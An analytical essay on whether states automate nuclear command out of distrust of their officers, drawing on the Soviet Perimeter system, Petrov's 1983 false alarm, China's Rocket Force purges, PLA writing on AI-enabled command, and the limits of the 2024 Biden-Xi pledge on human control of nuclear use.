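American commanders have been more reluctant to remove crews. In 2016 the general in charge of the US Air Force's nuclear bombers said of the planned B-21, "I like the man in the loop". But the United States has automated much of the rest of its nuclear system. In 1968 it introduced an automated network for sending emergency orders to its forces, and it can reportedly retarget its whole missile arsenal in ten seconds. So in nuclear forces too, automation alone is weak evidence that leaders distrust their officers.

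### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, is the best-known attempt to guarantee retaliation with a machine. It went on duty in 1985, according to a newspaper column on one of its developers, Colonel Valery Yarynich, in West Hawaii Today (2012). Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct its operation from interviews with former Soviet officers and other accounts:

1. During a crisis, someone in authority activates the system.
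2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff, the armed forces' top headquarters.
4. If it can't, and no order to halt arrives within a set time, launch authority passes to duty officers in an underground bunker. Accounts put the wait at between 15 minutes and an hour.
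5. The officers launch command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the surviving missiles.

Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, puts three officers in the bunker.

Accounts differ on how much these officers decided. RAND describes an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. This could mean that nobody decides or that someone junior does. Some former Soviet officials told interviewers that the Dead Hand never entered service, though they may have meant only a fully automatic version. Podvig uses the name Perimeter for the command rockets and treats the bunker as a separate reserve command post. He says outsiders don't know how much freedom its operators had. But he cites Soviet documents showing that a fully automatic mode, which planners discussed in the 1980s, lacked enough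 support among the leadership and never operated. Since Podvig relies on documents as well as memories, the best reading is that a person would have made the final decision.

Perimeter did take discretion away from some officers. Its command rockets could send launch orders straight to the silos, bypassing every intermediate headquarters, and the missiles could launch even if their crews were dead. Crews who were alive but unwilling would presumably have been unable to stop the launch either. This part of the system comes closest to fitting the substitution thesis.

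Distrust of officers does not explain the rest of the system well. Soviet leaders watched their officers closely, yet they arranged for a few of them, in a bunker and out of contact, to inherit the power to destroy the United States. Leaders who worried mainly about disloyalty would be unlikely to choose this, however carefully they picked the crew. They did limit when the crew could act. According to Podvig, the reserve post could act only after the leadership had sent the preliminary command, and only if it could confirm both nuclear explosions and the loss of the leaders and their central command post. A rebellious crew therefore could not start a war whenever it chose.

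### Why the Soviet Union built it

Podvig's explanation is that Soviet leaders feared a decapitating strike, which would kill them before they could order retaliation. Soviet strategy was to absorb an attack and then strike back, which works only if somebody survives to give the order. The backup command posts, spare communication channels and rockets address this problem. None of them would help a General Secretary if his generals staged a coup without detonating a nuclear weapon.

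Former insiders have given another reason, which does involve distrust. WarfareSims' blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, say the system was meant to restrain the Soviet side. If retaliation was certain, a leader who saw an ambiguous warning had no need to launch at once for fear of losing his missiles. Zheleznyakov said the purpose was to "cool down all these hotheads". The worry was about rash decisions by leaders, whether military or civilian, not disloyalty among their subordinates. Perimeter gave those leaders more time but left the decision with them.

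This account would explain why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if the aim was to frighten Washington. But the men who built a doomsday system have an obvious reason to remember it as a safety device. Podvig also notes that Moscow didn't explain its other nuclear procedures to the Americans. The planners who proposed an automatic mode in the 1980s, however, wanted to notify the enemy when they activated it.

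The leadership's failure to back that mode somewhat supports the reluctance thesis. Soviet leaders had a strong military reason to let a machine retaliate but still wanted a person in the chain of command to assess the situation first. Podvig doesn't report their reasons, and they may have feared a technical fault more than a loss of political control. Russia appears to have kept the system, since Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* relays an Interfax report that Perimeter "has been modernized".

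### What Petrov's judgment was worth

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed the word "launch". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

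Petrov also had good reasons to doubt the warning. The operators' visual picture did not confirm the launches. An American attack without a preceding conflict was unlikely, and it would not have consisted of only a handful of missiles. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months earlier and had a record of false alarms. An investigation later found that its software had misread a signal in difficult lighting. The computer was programmed to recognize missiles, but Petrov could also judge whether an attack was plausible.

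Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly, as the popular version has it. Podvig points out that the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, where such alarms arrived with some regularity. Officers there would probably have recognized it as false without him. If they hadn't, the leadership could at most have issued the preliminary command, and would then normally have waited for confirmed explosions before ordering a launch. Petrov also wasn't disobeying anyone, since assessing alarms was his job. His case is therefore stronger evidence for giving officers discretion than for tolerating officers who take it without permission.

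An earlier incident may be better evidence because it involved an actual order. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent the command centers of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic instruction to go on combat alert. Only one of about 30 centers obeyed. The others recognized the mistake and ignored the standard procedure. Machines programmed to follow valid orders would all have gone on alert. But a ruler might worry that officers so ready to doubt a false order might also doubt a real one.

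Officers cause false alarms as well, sometimes from motives a machine lacks, such as wanting to impress a visitor. In January 1978 a senior Party official visited a radar site in the Soviet Far East, and its commander demonstrated the equipment by running the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The computer showed a missile attack from China. The alarm had reached every higher headquarters by the time the early-warning army called it off, about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

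A calculation with invented numbers shows why the procedure around these officers mattered so much. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year and never misses a real attack, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. Any given alarm then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. A machine that launched on every alarm would start a war in its first year or two. Officers who dismissed 99 of every 100 false alarms would still start one every century, on average. Waiting for explosions before launching would remove nearly all the remaining risk, and the Soviet leadership could wait because it expected enough missiles to survive.

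A country that plans to launch on warning, before the first enemy warhead lands, gives up this protection and depends far more on the person or machine that evaluates the alarm.

### The Rocket Force after the 2023 purge

In July 2023 Xi Jinping replaced the commander of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, and its political commissar. The Party usually relies on commissars to check commanders, so replacing the commissar, Xu Zhongbo, along with the commander, Li Yuchao, suggests that this check had failed in the Rocket Force.

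Xi responded by bringing in outsiders, giving the command to Wang Houbin from the navy and making Xu Xisheng, from the air force, political commissar. Neither had built his career among the missile officers he was to supervise, so neither was likely to belong to their networks. This old method of dealing with distrust requires no technology, but it did not work for long. In October 2025 the Party announced that it had expelled Wang, along with He Weidong and Miao Hua.

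A supporter of the substitution thesis could reply that a leader who has tried both insiders and outsiders is running out of candidates. That would give him a motive to automate the Rocket Force's chain of command, but there is no public evidence that he responded by doing so.

The purge also coincided with a nuclear buildup that gives China other reasons to automate. A Pentagon report summarized by the Arms Control Association put China's warhead count in the low 600s and found solid-fueled missiles, which can launch quickly, in about 100 silos in new fields in the northwest. The Australian Naval Institute's review of *China's Quest for Military Supremacy* mentions a move toward a launch-on-warning posture, which would leave Beijing only minutes to evaluate an alarm. Any government with so little time would want software to help, whether or not it trusted its generals.

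Horowitz and colleagues add that Chinese officials have worried more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one. They link China's investment in decision-support systems partly to this fear. The fear is reasonable because China's arsenal is small and a surprise attack might destroy most of it. American officials, who have many more weapons at sea, worry more about false alarms.

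China's nuclear buildup may eventually help show whether its interest in automation comes from fear of a first strike or distrust of officers. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect China to have around 1,500 warheads by 2035. If the motive is fear of a first strike, that interest should weaken as more of its weapons become likely to survive one. It should grow if the motive is distrust, because a larger force on higher alert will require Beijing to trust more people with armed missiles. The comparison is imperfect because launch on warning could keep demand for fast software high in either case.

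### The evidence behind Nouwens's suggestion

Meia Nouwens suggests that the PLA might turn to AI-enabled command "to overcome potential disloyalty". This seems to fit the Rocket Force, because her summary for the National Bureau of Asian Research singles out corruption in "services of strategic importance", and the Rocket Force's missiles make it among the most strategically important services.

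Her full chapter, in *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military* (2025), offers little support for the link. She studies two uses of AI, battlefield command systems and simulation. She says she chose them because they address poor decision-making in battle and a lack of combat experience, which the PLA has identified as its own weaknesses. Both are matters of competence. She cites no Chinese text that recommends AI as a remedy for disloyal officers, either in her analysis of the two technologies or in her conclusion.

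Where the chapter discusses political control, the concern is whether the machines would be reliable. An automated command system's decisions would have to stay in line with the Party's priorities, and Nouwens reports that Chinese writers fear training data could carry "preset political stances" from other cultures. She also cites tests by a Western research organization in which the Chinese model DeepSeek tended to recommend more hawkish and escalatory responses, particularly in questions involving Western countries. A party that automated command because it distrusted its generals might therefore have to check the software for political bias.

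The chapter discusses an April 2019 PLA Daily article in which three researchers at the Academy of Military Science divide command into three levels. At the tactical level, AI would take over tasks such as air defense because people react too slowly, but humans would keep politically sensitive missions such as special operations. At the campaign level, AI would take over some decisions. Nouwens's examples include when to begin and end a campaign and "the right to appoint and remove campaign-level commanders".

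No other Chinese text discussed here would give software power over officers' careers. The Party normally guards that power closely, and a machine that could dismiss a general mid-campaign would be a powerful means of control. The phrase may mean something more modest, such as quickly naming a successor to a commander who has been killed. According to Nouwens, the researchers' reason is speed, since they expect campaigns to become shorter.

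At the strategic level, the researchers would allow AI only to assist. Humans would keep the power to start and end wars, appoint strategic commanders, and control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They argue that these decisions involve politics, economics and diplomacy, and carry high risks. If distrust of officers were behind their proposals, it would be odd to exclude nuclear weapons. But the arrangement would suit a leader who wanted to keep the largest decisions for himself and was willing to let machines make some of his generals' decisions.

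Nouwens notes a gap in the scheme, since a tactical or campaign decision can have strategic effects. The DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Suppose a campaign-level program orders a brigade of conventionally armed DF-26s to disperse and prepare to fire. American satellite images might appear to show preparation for a nuclear strike. The program would then have made nuclear war more likely without making any decision about nuclear weapons.

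### What the 2024 pledge covers

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese military researchers had taken the same position in PLA Daily five years earlier, so the pledge probably required no change in Chinese plans. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz still described the commitment as informal and argued for a binding agreement that would include more of the nine nuclear powers.

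The pledge concerns one decision in a longer process, and software could do much of the rest.

| Task | What software might do | Does the pledge cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Detect missiles and judge whether they are an attack | No |
| Planning | Prepare options for retaliation and recommend one | No |
| Decision | Decide to use a nuclear weapon | Yes |
| Transmission | Send the order straight to missiles, bypassing headquarters and crews | No |
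| Delivery | Steer an uncrewed bomber or torpedo to its target | Probably not, if a person ordered the strike |

The pledge also doesn't specify which human has to decide. Perimeter, as Podvig describes it, would have complied, since the officers in the bunker were human. A system in which Xi alone gave the order and machines carried it to every silo without any officer's cooperation would also comply. The pledge therefore rules out a machine that decides on nuclear war by itself, but would allow a leader to remove every officer between himself and the missiles.

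Bypassing officers has drawbacks even for a leader who trusts only himself, because launch procedures may require their participation. The Soviet preliminary command required a conference call that probably had to include the General Secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig thinks the General Secretary almost certainly couldn't order a launch alone. If China's procedure also calls for several senior people to confer, the purges have left it short of participants. Lim reported in War on the Rocks that the post of chief of the Joint Staff Department was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution.

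Leaving warning outside the pledge could matter a great deal, because a leader who relies on a computer's assessment may have little real choice. The KGB, the Soviet Union's main security and intelligence service, developed a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of power with the United States and indicate when a preemptive nuclear strike had become necessary. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched what their leaders already feared, and the program converted those fears into numbers. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders, many of whom had trained as engineers, may have found the numbers especially convincing. Lim expects the same problem in the PLA, where frightened officers supply the data that machines rely on. The 2024 pledge would allow China to use a similar program as long as a person gave the final order.

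Chinese interest in these other uses has continued. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* describes Chinese debates about the benefits and risks of bringing AI into the nuclear enterprise, including its command and communications.

The pledge is weak evidence of what either country does. Schwartz and Horowitz think compliance with even a formal ban would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify, because the forbidden part is software and no government will show an enemy its source code. Making the pledge also required little sacrifice. A leader who wants personal control of nuclear weapons could sincerely promise not to give it to a machine, and one secretly planning to automate could make the same promise. Biden also made the pledge, so it can't be evidence of anything peculiar to authoritarian rule.

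An announcement that China had automated its nuclear forces wouldn't be reliable evidence either, because a government might gain from bluffing. In *Out of the Loop*, a 2025 paper, Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a threat becomes more credible when a leader seems unable to take it back. They asked British MPs and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some respondents were told that an automated system would carry out the threat. The public was about 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat when it was automated. MPs were nine points more willing to back down from an automated threat, although on average they didn't find it more believable.

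Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that claims of automation may be more convincing when they come from autocracies "known not to trust their military". Xi's purges could therefore make foreigners more likely to believe that he had handed nuclear launch to a machine, even if he had not.
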